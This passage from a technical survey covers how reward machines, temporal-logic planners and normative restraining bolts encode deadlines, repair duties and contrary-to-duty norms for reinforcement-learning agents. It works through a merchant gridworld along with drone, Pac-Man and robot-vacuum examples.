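Contract automata can also count. In one example from Azzopardi and colleagues, a customer who accepts a music service's offer may listen to a piece up to three times. The automaton has one state for each number of plays left, from three down to zero. States can track the number of steps left to pay a debt in the same way.

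### Deadlines

The chain $\neg enter \otimes pay$ does not specify when the merchant has to pay. A prohibition is broken at a definite moment, but failing to pay is a violation only once the deadline has passed. Neufeld and colleagues use three kinds of obligation, which differ in how they treat time. In the table, $b$ is the condition that triggers the duty, $a$ is what the agent must bring about, and $\delta$ is the deadline.

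| Kind | What the agent must do once $b$ is true | Compliance formula | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Make $a$ true at that step | always $(b \to a)$ | eventually $(b \wedge \neg a)$ |
| Maintenance | Keep $a$ true up to and including the deadline | always $(b \to (\delta$ releases $a))$ | eventually $(b \wedge (\neg\delta$ until $\neg a))$ |
| Achievement | Make $a$ true at least once before the deadline | always $(b \to (a$ releases $\neg\delta))$ | eventually $(b \wedge (\neg a$ until $\delta))$ |

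The merchant's duty to unload when attacked is a punctual obligation. A duty to keep a positive bank balance for 30 days is a maintenance obligation, and a duty to pay a bill within 30 days is an achievement obligation. Under the last formula, a payment made on the same step as the deadline is too late.

Neufeld and colleagues tested one achievement obligation on the merchant, which had to get from home to the market before sundown or lose 50 points. After 5,000 training games, it took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time. This is one result on one map, but it shows that ordinary Q-learning can learn to meet a deadline when the automaton records that the duty is open.

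Whether a duty outlasts a missed deadline depends on its purpose. Governatori and colleagues, in their 2007 paper on deadlines, contrast a late payment with a late wedding cake. A customer who misses the deadline for a bill still has to pay it and may also owe a fine. A baker who misses the wedding no longer has to deliver the cake, because the wedding is over, but may lose the right to payment. Maintenance obligations never outlast their deadlines, because the deadline is when they end.

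A designer can decide whether a duty continues after a violation without realising it. In the method of Neufeld and colleagues, the automaton for an achievement obligation returns to its initial state after a violation, so the agent takes the penalty and the duty ends. This suits the wedding cake but not the bill, which is still owed after the deadline. The automaton for a maintenance obligation returns to the state it was in just before the violation, where the duty is still in force, so it can penalise another violation before the deadline.

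### A reward machine for a debt

The norm "do not enter; if you do, pay within three steps" can now be written as a reward machine. The label "enter" is true whenever the merchant steps into a closed cell, even from another closed cell. Paying the warden takes a whole step, so the merchant can't enter and pay at the same time. It can pay anywhere, and each payment takes 20 points from its task reward. The machine deducts 10 points for each entry and 50 for a missed deadline. Each box in the table gives the next state and the machine's reward.

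| Present state | Enter | Pay | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debt | Three steps left, −10 | No debt, 0 | No debt, 0 |
| Three steps left | Two steps left, −10 | No debt, 0 | Two steps left, 0 |
| Two steps left | One step left, −10 | No debt, 0 | One step left, 0 |
| One step left | Three steps left, −60 | No debt, 0 | No debt, −50 |

A merchant that enters on step 0 can pay on step 1, 2 or 3. It loses 10 points for entering and another 20 if it pays, for a total of 30. If it has not paid by the end of step 3, it loses 50 instead of 20, for a total of 60. The −60 in the bottom row combines the 50-point penalty for missing the deadline with the 10-point penalty for a new entry, which starts a new debt.

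With $\gamma = 1$, the merchant loses nothing by staying out, 30 points by entering and paying, and 60 by entering and not paying. The two-state automaton could not represent these three levels. In the product of the game and the machine, the merchant can therefore learn to pay when it is in debt and to keep its money when it isn't.

The table has only twelve transitions, but the designer has already made several decisions about the norm in filling them in.

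#### Does payment cancel the original penalty?

In the table, the merchant still loses 10 points for entering even if it pays the 20 points. The designer can cancel this penalty by changing the reward for paying from 0 to +10 in the three states with a debt. The merchant then loses only the 20 points it pays.

Whether there is a refund matters more when the repair itself doesn't lower the merchant's score, as when an apology is enough. With a refund, entering and apologising scores the same as staying out, so the merchant has no reason to prefer either. Without one, staying out scores 10 points more, which fits Governatori's view that a compensated violation is lawful but less than ideal. How refunds affect an agent that plans ahead depends on the size and timing of the penalties.

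Refunds also need more memory. A merchant can enter three times before the first deadline, losing 30 points, and then make one payment. To refund all 30, the machine must record how many entries the payment covers. It needs one state for three steps left, two for two steps left and three for one step left, plus "no debt", for a total of seven states instead of four.

#### Does an unpaid debt lapse?

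In the table, the merchant that misses the deadline loses 50 points and goes back to "no debt". To make the debt persist, we could add an "overdue" state that the merchant can leave only by paying. But if the machine issues no further penalties in that state, the merchant has no reason to leave it, since it would lose 20 points by paying and gain nothing. Paying would also increase its losses from later entries, because a merchant with no debt that enters again must either pay or lose another 50 points, while one that is already overdue loses only 10. The merchant therefore loses guidance just as it would in a sink, even though this state has an exit.

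Interest fixes part of this. Suppose the merchant loses 5 points for every step it stays overdue, and paying stops the interest at once. The merchant then does better to pay if more than four steps of the game are left, because four steps of interest add up to the 20 points that payment costs. With fewer than four steps left, it does better to leave the debt unpaid.

The merchant may also miss a deadline because it had no chance to pay. In Azzopardi and colleagues' approach, if one party has a duty that needs the other's cooperation, the other must make it possible and is in violation if it doesn't. A reward machine for a single agent has no second party to blame. If the merchant could pay only in the warden's presence, the table would still deduct 50 points when no warden came by. The designer could add a label for the warden's presence and stop the clock while the warden is away.

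#### Does one payment settle two violations?

Suppose the merchant enters on steps 0 and 2 and pays on step 3. The machine goes back to "no debt", and the merchant has lost 40 points, 10 for each entry and 20 for the payment. Two separate payments would have brought the total to 60.

The usual achievement formula also lets one payment count for two entries. "Always, if enter, then pay releases not-deadline" requires a payment after each entry and before the deadline, but not a separate payment for each entry. That is fine if the payment buys access for the day, but if it covers damage, a single payment leaves the second visit's damage unpaid.

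The table is also lenient if the merchant never pays. On step 3 the first debt runs out and the machine returns to "no debt". The second entry should have given the merchant until step 5, but its debt is erased too, so the merchant loses 70 points instead of the 120 it would lose for missing two deadlines. To penalize every missed deadline, the machine has to record which of the last three steps created a debt that is still open. Each step either did or didn't, which gives $2^3 = 8$ states. These eight states are also enough to require a separate payment for each entry, with each payment settling the oldest debt.

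This record grows quickly with the length of the deadline. For a deadline of 30 steps, it needs $2^{30}$ states, more than a billion, whereas a single countdown like the one in the table needs 31. Using the countdown to save space also means that overlapping debts merge.

#### What if the game ends first?

Suppose the merchant leaves the last closed cell and reaches the market one step later, which ends the game. It still has time to pay, so the machine deducts nothing for the open debt. Two natural translations of the norm disagree about whether the merchant has complied. In the achievement formula from the table of obligations, the deadline is an event. If the game ends before that event, the merchant has not violated the formula. One could also write the three steps out:

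$$\text{always } \big(enter \to \text{next } (pay \vee \text{next } (pay \vee \text{next } pay))\big)$$

In LTLf, "next" is false on the last step because no step follows it. A merchant that ends the game in debt therefore violates this formula, even if it entered on the last step and never had a chance to pay. With a weaker version of "next", which is true on the last step, ending in debt would again not count as a violation.

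The designer can add a rule to the reward machine for debts still open when the game ends. Forgiving them lets the merchant enter closed cells near the market for 10 points each. Deducting the 50-point penalty gives the merchant a reason to pay before it finishes, but is harsh if it has no step left. Collecting the 20 points automatically avoids both problems, but the merchant then no longer has to settle the debt itself. The designer could also keep the game running until the deadline passes. If the trainer stops games at a time limit that the merchant can't observe, any charge at the end will seem random to it.

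### Why a finite automaton can't count every debt

Suppose now that debts never lapse and each entry needs its own payment. If there is no limit on how many times the merchant can enter, no finite automaton can determine whether it has paid for every entry.

To see why, suppose that one with $n$ states could. Consider $n + 1$ merchants that have entered $0, 1, \dots, n$ times and have paid nothing. There are more merchants than states, so at least two of their automata must be in the same state. Suppose these two merchants have entered $i$ and $j$ times, with $i < j$. Now let both pay $i$ times. The first is out of debt and the second still owes $j - i$ payments. But their automata started from the same state and read the same inputs, so they are in the same state again and must give the same answer for both merchants.

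This argument doesn't apply to the eight-state machine, because its debts lapse after three steps, so no more than three can be open at once. A fixed limit on the length of the game also limits the number of debts. In a game of 200 steps, the merchant can enter at most 200 times, so 201 states are enough to count its debts. Q-learning may then need up to 201 table entries for each action in each cell, and it has to visit them often enough to learn from them. Storing the number of debts in the environment instead of in the automaton doesn't reduce the number of entries.

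Capping the count of debts reduces the number of states the machine needs. If the machine counts only up to three debts, a merchant that already owes three payments can enter again without owing a fourth. Only the 10-point penalty for each entry then discourages it from entering, so a designer who caps the debts should not make that penalty refundable.

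## How can planners and verifiers rank one violation as worse than another?

A reward machine ranks violations only through the points it deducts. Some planning methods rank them directly, by ordering the runs in which the agent has broken a norm. A planner computes a course of action from a model of the environment, so it can compare whole runs before the agent moves. A verifier checks whether a finished policy satisfies a formula, which may describe what the agent does after a violation.

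### Counting the steps that break a norm

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) addresses planning with sets of temporal-logic formulas that no single run can fully satisfy. The designer gives each formula a reward, and the planner looks for the run with the highest total reward from the formulas it satisfies. The algorithm finds this run with a single synthesis procedure instead of trying every subset of formulas, since even ten formulas have 1,024 subsets. The environment must be deterministic, so each action has only one possible outcome.

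Suppose the merchant's norms 1 and 2 carry rewards of 10 and 100. Every route to the market breaks norm 1, so the merchant loses those 10 points, but it can still earn the 100 by unloading for the bandits. A run either satisfies norm 1 or doesn't, so entering the second dangerous area loses no further points and the merchant has no reason to avoid it. Separate automata with one-off penalties also gave the merchant no reason to avoid it.

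*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) measures how much of a run breaks a rule. A run's "level of unsafety" is the smallest amount that must be removed for the rule's automaton to accept the rest. This amount is a number of steps for a discrete sequence and a length of time for a moving vehicle.

Say the merchant spends two steps in the first dangerous area, with the attack on the second of them, and cutting through the other area takes three more steps in danger but involves no bandits. The counts are then:

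| Course | Steps to erase for norm 1 | Steps to erase for norm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unload, go round | 2 | 0 |
| Unload, cut through | 5 | 0 |
| Fight, go round | 2 | 1 |
| Fight, cut through | 5 | 1 |

The planner compares these counts lexicographically, starting with the most important norm and moving to the next only to break a tie. If norm 2 is more important, the rows are already in order from best to worst. If norm 1 is more important, the two middle rows swap places, but unloading and going round still comes first. The second area now affects the ranking even though the merchant has already broken norm 1.

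The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains how a planner finds the best run by combining the environment with the rules' automata, giving each violation a weight, and searching for the shortest path through the result. Task performance decides only between runs that tie on every rule. A merchant that plans this way won't fight, however much ore it could gain, whereas under a reward machine a large enough profit outweighs the penalty.

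Work on driving still uses this approach. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), the vehicle first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. It uses minimum-violation planning only if there is none, for example because another driver has broken a rule. Signal temporal logic has robustness measures, which give each rule a number instead of true or false. A value of zero or more guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the rule. Because the vehicle breaks a rule on purpose, the paper recommends that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve the manoeuvre.

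### Suspending a norm at a cost

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) applies a similar idea to environments that involve chance. It starts from a problem the merchant also has: if the agent cannot obey all its norms, every policy has zero probability of satisfying them all.

Their solution is to let the agent suspend a norm. At each step it chooses an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If $q$ is the present state of the norm's automaton, $\sigma$ the labels of the step, $\delta$ the transition function and $w$ the norm's weight, then:

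$$\text{next state} = \begin{cases} \delta(q,\sigma) & \text{if the agent keeps the norm, at cost } 0 \\ q & \text{if the agent suspends the norm, at cost } w \end{cases}$$

Suspending a norm for one step has the same effect on the automaton as erasing that step. A merchant that suspends norm 1 while it is in danger keeps the automaton out of its sink, and the norm applies again as soon as the merchant leaves the area. If norm 1 has weight 10, norm 2 has weight 100 and there is no discounting, the total weights of the suspensions for the four courses in the table are 20, 50, 120 and 150, so the merchant unloads and goes round.

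Kasenberg and Scheutz give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose norms have weights of 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not talking to people while they are speaking, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for not letting anyone get injured. If someone is talking and about to walk into a harmful mess, it is better for the robot to interrupt, violating the norm with weight 5, than to let that person get hurt.

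The agent incurs these costs at every step of a suspension, so a long minor violation can outweigh a short serious one. With a discount factor of 0.99, leaving the rooms dirty forever costs $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, half the cost of suspending the norm against damage for one step. With a factor of 0.999 it costs 1,000, five times as much, so the ranking reverses even though the designer has not changed the weights.

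Suspension also lets the agent avoid a duty to repair. Suppose a norm with a weight of 50 requires a merchant who enters the closed part of the forest to pay within three steps. A merchant that reaches the deadline without paying has to suspend the norm at every step from then on, at 50 points each time, or let the automaton fail. But if it had suspended the norm only on the step when it entered, the automaton would never have read "enter" and no duty to pay would have arisen. The level of unsafety has the same weakness, because erasing the step of entry also removes the unpaid debt. A designer who wants to preserve the duty has to forbid suspension on the step that triggers it.

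Chance adds another difficulty because the agent decides whether to suspend a norm when it chooses its action, before it knows the outcome. If it leaves norm 1 in force and then slips into a dangerous cell, the automaton goes to its sink. To rule this out, the agent has to suspend the norm whenever it might slip into such a cell, and it incurs the penalty even if it doesn't slip.

### Goals in order of preference

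A designer can also write the fallback into the goal. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) extends LTLf with an ordered disjunction ("this or, failing that, something else") and a conjunction in which one part has priority. The planner searches for the policy with the lowest expected dissatisfaction score in a labelled MDP.

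The ordered disjunction resembles Governatori and Rotolo's compensation operator, but it ranks goals and creates no duties. The merchant's goal might be "never be in danger, or failing that, always unload when attacked". Once the merchant has been in danger, it can no longer satisfy the first option but still has a reason to unload. It has no reason to avoid the second area unless the designer adds another option that mentions that area.

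When there is risk, the planner's choice depends on the scores given to the outcomes as well as their order. Suppose staying out of danger scores 0, entering and unloading scores 1, and entering without unloading scores 2. One path gives the merchant a 60 per cent chance of avoiding danger and a 40 per cent chance of an ambush in which it has no time to unload, so its expected score is $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$. Another path certainly leads through danger but lets the merchant unload, so it scores 1. The planner picks the ambush path because its expected score is lower. If the worst outcome scores 3 instead of 2, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but the ambush path's expected score rises to 1.2 and the planner picks the other path.

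*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) lets the designer leave some goals unranked. It combines the goals' automata into one and labels each state with the goals that the run would satisfy if it ended there. In one example, the goals are to reach $a$, to reach $b$ and to reach neither. Every state satisfies at least one of these goals, so there is no general "failed" state, and the preferences still apply at every point in the run.

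Each state in that example gets its rank from the best goal it satisfies. A run that reaches both $a$ and $b$ therefore ranks the same as one that reaches only $a$, the preferred goal. This makes sense for goals but can be too lenient for norms. If "never fight" is the top goal, a merchant that unloads gets the top rank whether or not it then cuts through the second area. To rank these two cases differently, the designer would have to add combinations, such as "never fight and stay out of the second area", as separate goals.

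### Ranking states of the world by the norms they break

Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017), in *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, deal with contrary-to-duty norms explicitly. In their example, a drone and a helicopter guard a harbour together with patrol boats:

1. A drone must always monitor the restricted area.
2. If no drone is monitoring it, a helicopter must.
3. If an unauthorised boat appears, at least one agent must intercept it.
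4. If no agent intercepts it, someone must report it to headquarters.
5. Drones should not reveal their location.

Norms 2 and 4 are the contrary-to-duty norms. The designer ranks failures to intercept or report as the most severe violations, followed by the helicopter's failure to monitor, and then by violations of norms 1 and 5.

The method uses this to compute which states of the world are better than others. A state where someone reports the boat but nobody intercepts it breaks only norm 3. If nobody reports it either, the state also breaks norm 4 and is worse, all else being equal. The severity ranking is used to compare states that break different norms. A drone that intercepts the boat reveals its location and stops monitoring, but this is better than letting the boat through, so the drone should intercept if the helicopter is low on fuel.

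Gasparini and colleagues object to putting all violations on one numerical scale, because enough minor violations would then add up to a major one. They compare severity to security classifications, where revealing one document from a higher level is worse than revealing any number from a lower level. Their planner improves the plan at the most severe level first, then at less severe levels without undoing the earlier gains. In their tests, a heuristic that concentrates on the most critical states halved the running time on the hardest problem without reducing plan quality.

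Strict levels have a drawback when outcomes are uncertain. A planner that always puts interception first will accept a guaranteed violation of norm 5 to reduce the risk of missing a boat by one in a million. Weights like Kasenberg and Scheutz's avoid this, but they let enough minor violations outweigh a serious one.

#### Preference tables

Calegari and colleagues rank situations using conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. A CP-net has a table for each feature of a situation, showing which value is better if everything else stays the same. That preference can depend on other features. In the town that forbids dogs, no dog is better than a dog. A fence is better than no fence if there is a dog, and worse if there isn't.

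To compare two situations, one looks for a chain of single changes from one to the other, each of which makes things worse. Here the chain runs through all four combinations:

1. No dog and no fence
2. No dog, but a fence
3. A dog behind a fence
4. A dog and no fence

In the third situation, the owner has violated the ban on dogs but met the CTD obligation, and in the fourth the owner has violated both. The second and third situations each involve one violation, and the town never said which was worse. The CP-net still ranks the third as worse, because removing the dog while leaving the fence in place is an improvement.

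The merchant's case is less simple because the CP-net doesn't rank an innocent merchant, which stays out of danger and keeps its goods, above one that enters and unloads. This example assumes that bandits attack everyone who enters. Staying out of danger is better than being in it, and unloading is better than keeping the goods when the merchant is in danger, but the norms give no preference about unloading otherwise. The two outcomes differ in both features, and no chain of worsening changes connects them.

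The designer can fix this with an explicit permission. Calegari and colleagues distinguish between permitting both options, which makes them equally good, and saying nothing, which leaves them incomparable. If the merchant may either keep or unload its goods outside the dangerous area, staying out and keeping them is as good as staying out and unloading them. Staying out and unloading is better than entering and unloading, so the CP-net now also ranks staying out and keeping the goods above entering and unloading, as one would expect.

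Calegari and colleagues prove that a CP-net can represent a primary obligation and its CTD obligation consistently, but they call the work preliminary and do not connect it to a planner. Comparing two situations in a CP-net is computationally hard in general, so it may become impractical with many features. If all features are yes-or-no and their dependencies form a tree, the time grows only linearly with the number of features. CP-nets also don't assign scores, so a planner can't use them to make risky choices like the merchant's choice between two paths.

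#### Norms as soft constraints

Hatschka and colleagues use answer-set programming, in which the designer writes rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that satisfy them all. A weak constraint is a rule that a set of conclusions may break, but with a penalty. Each weak constraint has a weight and a level. The solver minimises the total weight of the broken constraints at the highest level first, then at the next level down.

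Let $a$ be the primary duty and $b$ the CTD duty. A set of conclusions pays 1 at level 2 if it doesn't include the obligation to do $a$. It pays another 1 at level 2 if the agent doesn't do $a$ and the set doesn't include the obligation to do $b$. The program also charges 1 at level 1 for every obligation it derives, so that it doesn't invent any. Finally, a strict rule excludes any set in which something is obligatory and the agent doesn't do it. The cheapest sets then have these costs:

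| What the agent does | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 1 |
| $b$ but not $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 |

The solver chooses $a$, or $b$ if $a$ is impossible. Under the strict rule, if the agent doesn't do $a$, the obligation to do $a$ can't appear among the conclusions, so the only sign of the violation is its penalty. To find out which norms the agent broke, one has to check which constraints incurred penalties.

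The designer can choose between a strict priority and a trade-off for each pair of norms. If one norm has a higher level, no number of lower-level violations outweighs a violation of that norm. Within a level, the weights add up, so violating a norm of weight 3 is as bad as violating three norms of weight 1.

Hatschka and colleagues tested the encoding on a trained agent that plays Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player can sometimes eat the ghosts that chase it. The program filtered out actions that broke the norms. In one version, Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating any ghost. The agent ate an average of 0.002 blue and 0.043 orange ghosts per game and won 89.9 per cent of its games.

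The duty to stop resembles a CTD obligation, but it also applies when Pac-Man was allowed to eat the ghost. The published figures cover wins, scores, ghosts and running time, but not how often Pac-Man stopped when it should have. The test therefore shows that the program prevents most violations, but shows less about what happens after one. The program also has no automaton to serve as its memory, so once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, the system has to add that fact to every later set of conclusions.

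### Checking what a policy does after a violation

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic, which derives an agent's obligations from its rewards. The agent ought to ensure $A$ if every policy that maximises its expected reward ensures $A$. To check this, a program computes an optimal policy, removes all other actions from the MDP, and passes the result to a standard model checker, which calculates the probabilities in the formula. Checking each obligation the paper lists took 20 to 25 seconds on a model with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions.

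The general form of a CTD obligation in this logic is:

$$\text{ought}(A) \wedge \neg A \;\to\; \text{ought}(\text{next } B)$$

The formula is trivially true as long as the agent doesn't violate $A$, so checking it on normal runs would reveal nothing. The researchers therefore started from a violation. They tested a drone that may slip north towards a playground on its way to a checkpoint, forcing it to move north and checking its obligations from there. They report that the drone acquires a duty to make a return to the start at least 60 per cent likely. Any action succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so heading straight back satisfies this duty.

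The check covered only one formula on one small map, and the formula's trigger isn't quite a violation. The drone's first duty concerns only the probability of reaching the checkpoint, so a drone that chooses the right action but slips has still done its duty. The formula therefore uses the move north as its trigger instead of the failure of the first duty. The method would work just as well from a state that the agent reached through its own fault.

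Deriving obligations from rewards limits what the check can establish. A merchant that maximises its profit fights the bandits, so in this logic it ought to fight. A designer who checks whether the merchant ought to unload will get the answer "no" and learn that the rewards are wrong. But the check can't supply the missing norm, and the designer must already know what the merchant should do after a violation in order to ask about it.

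The paper also describes a method for changing a policy that fails a check. The method adjusts the policy until the probability of compliance reaches a threshold, then adjusts it to increase reward, and keeps alternating between the two. Requiring a 75 per cent chance of avoiding the playground reduced the drone's expected reward from 142 to almost 120. In a separate test on random maps, a shield blocked forbidden actions while the agent adjusted its policy for reward alone. When run without the shield, the resulting policy complied less than 20 per cent of the time on average.

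These policies depend only on the drone's current position. In another test, the drone was allowed to fly over the playground if it visited the checkpoint. The best policy that visited the checkpoint earned less than 40. The paper explains that the drone couldn't switch to the faster route afterward because it had no record of the visit. An agent has the same problem with a duty that depends on an earlier violation, unless its position shows whether the violation occurred, as it does when the drone is north of the start. Joining the environment to an automaton would provide the missing memory.

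In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) build the constraint into the search for a policy. Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the constraint and revises it one state at a time. In each state, it considers only actions that keep the probability of compliance high enough, and switches to one if that increases the expected reward. They prove that the algorithm reaches a policy that no single permitted change can improve.

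Such a policy can still be far from the best. On a map with six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy with an expected reward of 26.03, while the best compliant policy earned 78.71. Adding random changes helps the algorithm escape such policies. In tests that required avoiding a hazard on the way to a goal, the most successful setting found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs.

The algorithm doesn't help an agent that has already broken the constraint. Once the agent is in the hazard, the probability of having avoided it is zero whatever the agent does next, so the algorithm allows every action and chooses by reward. This is the same problem as the sink state, but without an automaton. Makarova and Abbas say they do not yet deal with conflicts between norms, and the algorithm can't start if no policy satisfies the constraint. A CTD obligation would need its own constraint that applies from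 the hazard onwards.

### What the methods need to know in advance

Most of these methods need a model of the environment to rank violations. The minimum-violation planner of 2013 has to know where each action leads, and the methods of Kasenberg and Scheutz, Li and colleagues, and Makarova and Abbas need the probability of each outcome. The windy-drone method was tested with unknown rewards on 24 random maps, but the agent still knew how likely each move was to succeed. A merchant that learns by Q-learning doesn't have these probabilities. It could estimate them from experience, but the estimates would be poorest for the situations that follow a violation, because a well-trained agent rarely breaks its norms.

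Hatschka and colleagues' program needs less, because it only filters the actions of an agent that has already learned to play, but it still needs rules that connect the norms to individual moves. "Do not eat the ghost" becomes a list of positions from which a move could lead to eating it, and even this simple norm took many constraints. Hatschka and colleagues expect more trouble with duties to maintain a condition, such as keeping a child dry, because the agent has to prevent everything that might make the child wet.

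The papers on minimum violation, suspension and ordered goals aim to handle conflicting or ranked requirements rather than contrary-to-duty norms. The implications for the merchant follow from the papers' definitions, but the experiments don't test those implications.

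## How do separate penalties for each norm guide an agent after a violation?

A merchant that learns by trial and error has no model to plan with, so it can learn a ranking of violations only from its rewards. Restraining bolts guide an agent through such rewards. In the original version by De Giacomo and colleagues, a bolt is a set of pairs $(\varphi_i, r_i)$, where $\varphi_i$ is a formula and $r_i$ is the reward the agent receives whenever its trace so far satisfies $\varphi_i$.

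The bolts in their experiments mostly described tasks. In the video game Breakout, the agent had to knock out columns of bricks from left to right. A robot at a cocktail party had to bring every guest exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. The robot could not recognise guests or tell their ages, but the bolt had access to that information. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to make all four deliveries correctly after about a minute. Each training game ended as soon as the trace satisfied the formula, so the agent could not collect the same reward repeatedly. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee compliance, even after training, because a designer can write a bolt that requires something the agent cannot do.

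### Why rewards for compliance lead to delay

Unlike a delivery, a conditional norm is satisfied even when the agent does nothing. Take the rule "always, if at a tree, do not extract". Until the merchant takes wood, every trace satisfies this formula, even if the merchant has never seen a tree. The automaton starts in a final state, so the bolt rewards the merchant at every step, whether or not the norm applies. The designer can't end the game when the trace satisfies the formula, because the game would end at the first step.

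A merchant can therefore earn more by making the game last longer, which is why Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles. In the example from their 2024 paper, the merchant stands in a dangerous cell, with a rock two steps ahead, a tree four steps ahead and the market ten steps ahead. It earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it sells, and the bolt adds $r$ for every step that complies with the rule about trees. The merchant can fight its way out and take only the ore, or take both ore and wood. It can also stay where it is and try to flee fifteen times, until its injuries end the game and cost it 50 points. The values of the three courses are:

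$$V_{\text{ore}} = 50\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^{10} + r\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i$$

$$V_{\text{both}} = 50\gamma^2 + 50\gamma^4 + 200\gamma^{10} + r\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i - r\gamma^4$$

$$V_{\text{stay}} = r\sum_{i=0}^{14}\gamma^i - 50\gamma^{15}$$

The merchant should take only the ore. For that to beat taking both, $r$ must be greater than $50 + 100\gamma^6$, which is 103.14 when $\gamma = 0.9$. For it to beat staying, $r$ must satisfy

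$$r < \frac{50 + 100\gamma^8 + 50\gamma^{13}}{\gamma^8 \sum_{i=0}^{4}\gamma^i}$$

which comes to 59.99. No reward meets both conditions. The next table shows what happens with a reward below the lower limit and with one above it.

| Course | Task reward only | With 50 per compliant step | With 110 per compliant step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the ore | 75 | 401 | 792 |
| Take ore and wood | 143 | 436 | 787 |
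| Stay and try to flee | −10 | 387 | 863 |

With a penalty of 50 points, the merchant still takes the wood. With a penalty of 110, it would rather leave the wood than take it, but it does best by never leaving the bandits.

Giving the merchant a reward of $r$ for every compliant step is the same as giving it $r$ for every step and deducting $r$ for every step that breaks the norm. The deduction discourages violations, as the designer intended. The problem comes from the reward for every step, which the merchant receives whether or not it complies and which only encourages it to prolong the game.

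The limits depend on the example's assumption that the merchant loses only one step's reward for taking wood. Under the paper's definition of a bolt, the automaton for an "always" formula can't return to a final state after a violation, so the merchant would lose $r$ on every later step too. The lower limit then falls to about 22.0, and a reward of 40 would make taking only the ore the best of the three courses. If the merchant could keep trying to flee forever, the upper limit would fall to about 21.6, and again no reward would work. So whether a suitable reward exists may depend on the map. Even where one exists, the bolt no longer guides a merchant that has taken wood once, because the merchant has no compliance reward left to lose.

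De Giacomo and colleagues also show how to avoid the delay. They mark the end of the game with the label "Done", and a formula that includes this label can withhold the reward until then. In the merchant's example, a single reward of 200 points at the market would be enough. At the start of the game, this reward is worth $200 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 70 points, slightly more than the 68 points the merchant gains by taking the wood, and any delay reduces its value further. But a merchant that takes wood once loses the whole reward, so it has no reason to spare the next tree. Neufeld and colleagues do not report a comparison with this version.

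### From rewards to penalties

Neufeld and colleagues keep only the point deduction. They draw on Alan Ross Anderson, who proposed defining obligation through sanctions in 1958. He took "$p$ is obligatory" to mean that if $p$ fails, a sanction necessarily follows. A logic of necessity and possibility can express this without a separate operator for obligation. In a normative restraining bolt (NRB), the sanction is the number of points deducted.

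An NRB is a set of pairs $(\psi_i, -r_i)$, one for each norm, where $\psi_i$ is the norm's violation specification and $r_i$ is positive. Negating a norm's compliance formula gives its violation specification. The two columns of formulas in the earlier table of punctual, maintenance and achievement obligations are related in this way.

Each violation specification has its own automaton, which enters a final state when the agent breaks the norm. Let $q_i$ be the present state of automaton $i$, $F_i$ its final states, and $\ell$ the labels of the present step, including the agent's action. The agent then learns from this reward:

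$$R'(q_1,\dots,q_N,s,a) = R(s,a) - \sum_{i\,:\,\delta_i(q_i,\ell)\,\in\,F_i} r_i$$

The sum covers the norms whose automata are in a final state after this step. If there are none, the agent receives only its task reward, so the bolt has no effect unless the agent breaks a norm. Each transition function fits in a small table, so the agent can look up transitions during training without running a theorem prover.

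In the example with the tree, the penalty for taking wood must again exceed 103.14, but now it has no upper limit. With a penalty of 120, taking only the ore is worth 75 points, taking both is worth 64, and staying with the bandits is worth −10. Raising the penalty further does not change the value of staying, because the merchant earns nothing from the bolt while it waits.

Keeping a separate term for each norm in the sum also preserves the contrary-to-duty (CTD) obligation, which a single formula for all the norms would absorb. A merchant that has broken norm 1 by being in danger can still avoid a second penalty by obeying norm 2, which requires it to unload if bandits attack while it is in danger.

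### Resetting the automaton after a violation

By the formula above, an automaton that stayed in its final state after a violation would cost the agent $r_i$ at every later step, which is why Neufeld and colleagues reset it. Suppose norm 1 carries a penalty of 5 points. The merchant unloads in the first dangerous area, leaves it, crosses a safe cell, and then either enters the second area or goes round it. These are its penalties for norm 1:

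| Step | What the merchant does | Without a reset | With a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unloads in the first dangerous area | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | Moves out of that area | −5 | −5 |
| 3 | Crosses a safe cell | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | Acts in the second dangerous area | −5 | −5 |
| 4 | Acts in a safe cell on the way round | −5 | 0 |

Without a reset, both versions of step 4 receive the same penalty. With a reset, the merchant loses 5 points for each step it spends in danger and none for the other steps.

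The reset doesn't affect the merchant's choice during the first attack. At that point the automaton for norm 2 is still in its initial state, so fighting brings a new penalty with or without the reset.

In their 2025 follow-up, Neufeld and colleagues write this reset, and the different one for maintenance obligations, into the way the automata move:

$$q_i' = \begin{cases} \delta_i(q_i,\ell) & \text{if this state is not final} \\ \text{the initial state} & \text{if it is final and the norm is punctual or an achievement norm} \\ q_i & \text{if it is final and the norm is a maintenance norm} \end{cases}$$

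Under the earlier rule, a merchant who enters the closed part of the forest must keep to the path until it leaves. If the automaton went back to its initial state when the merchant strayed, the duty would lapse, because "enter" was true only on the step when the merchant came in. Going back to the previous state keeps the duty in force.

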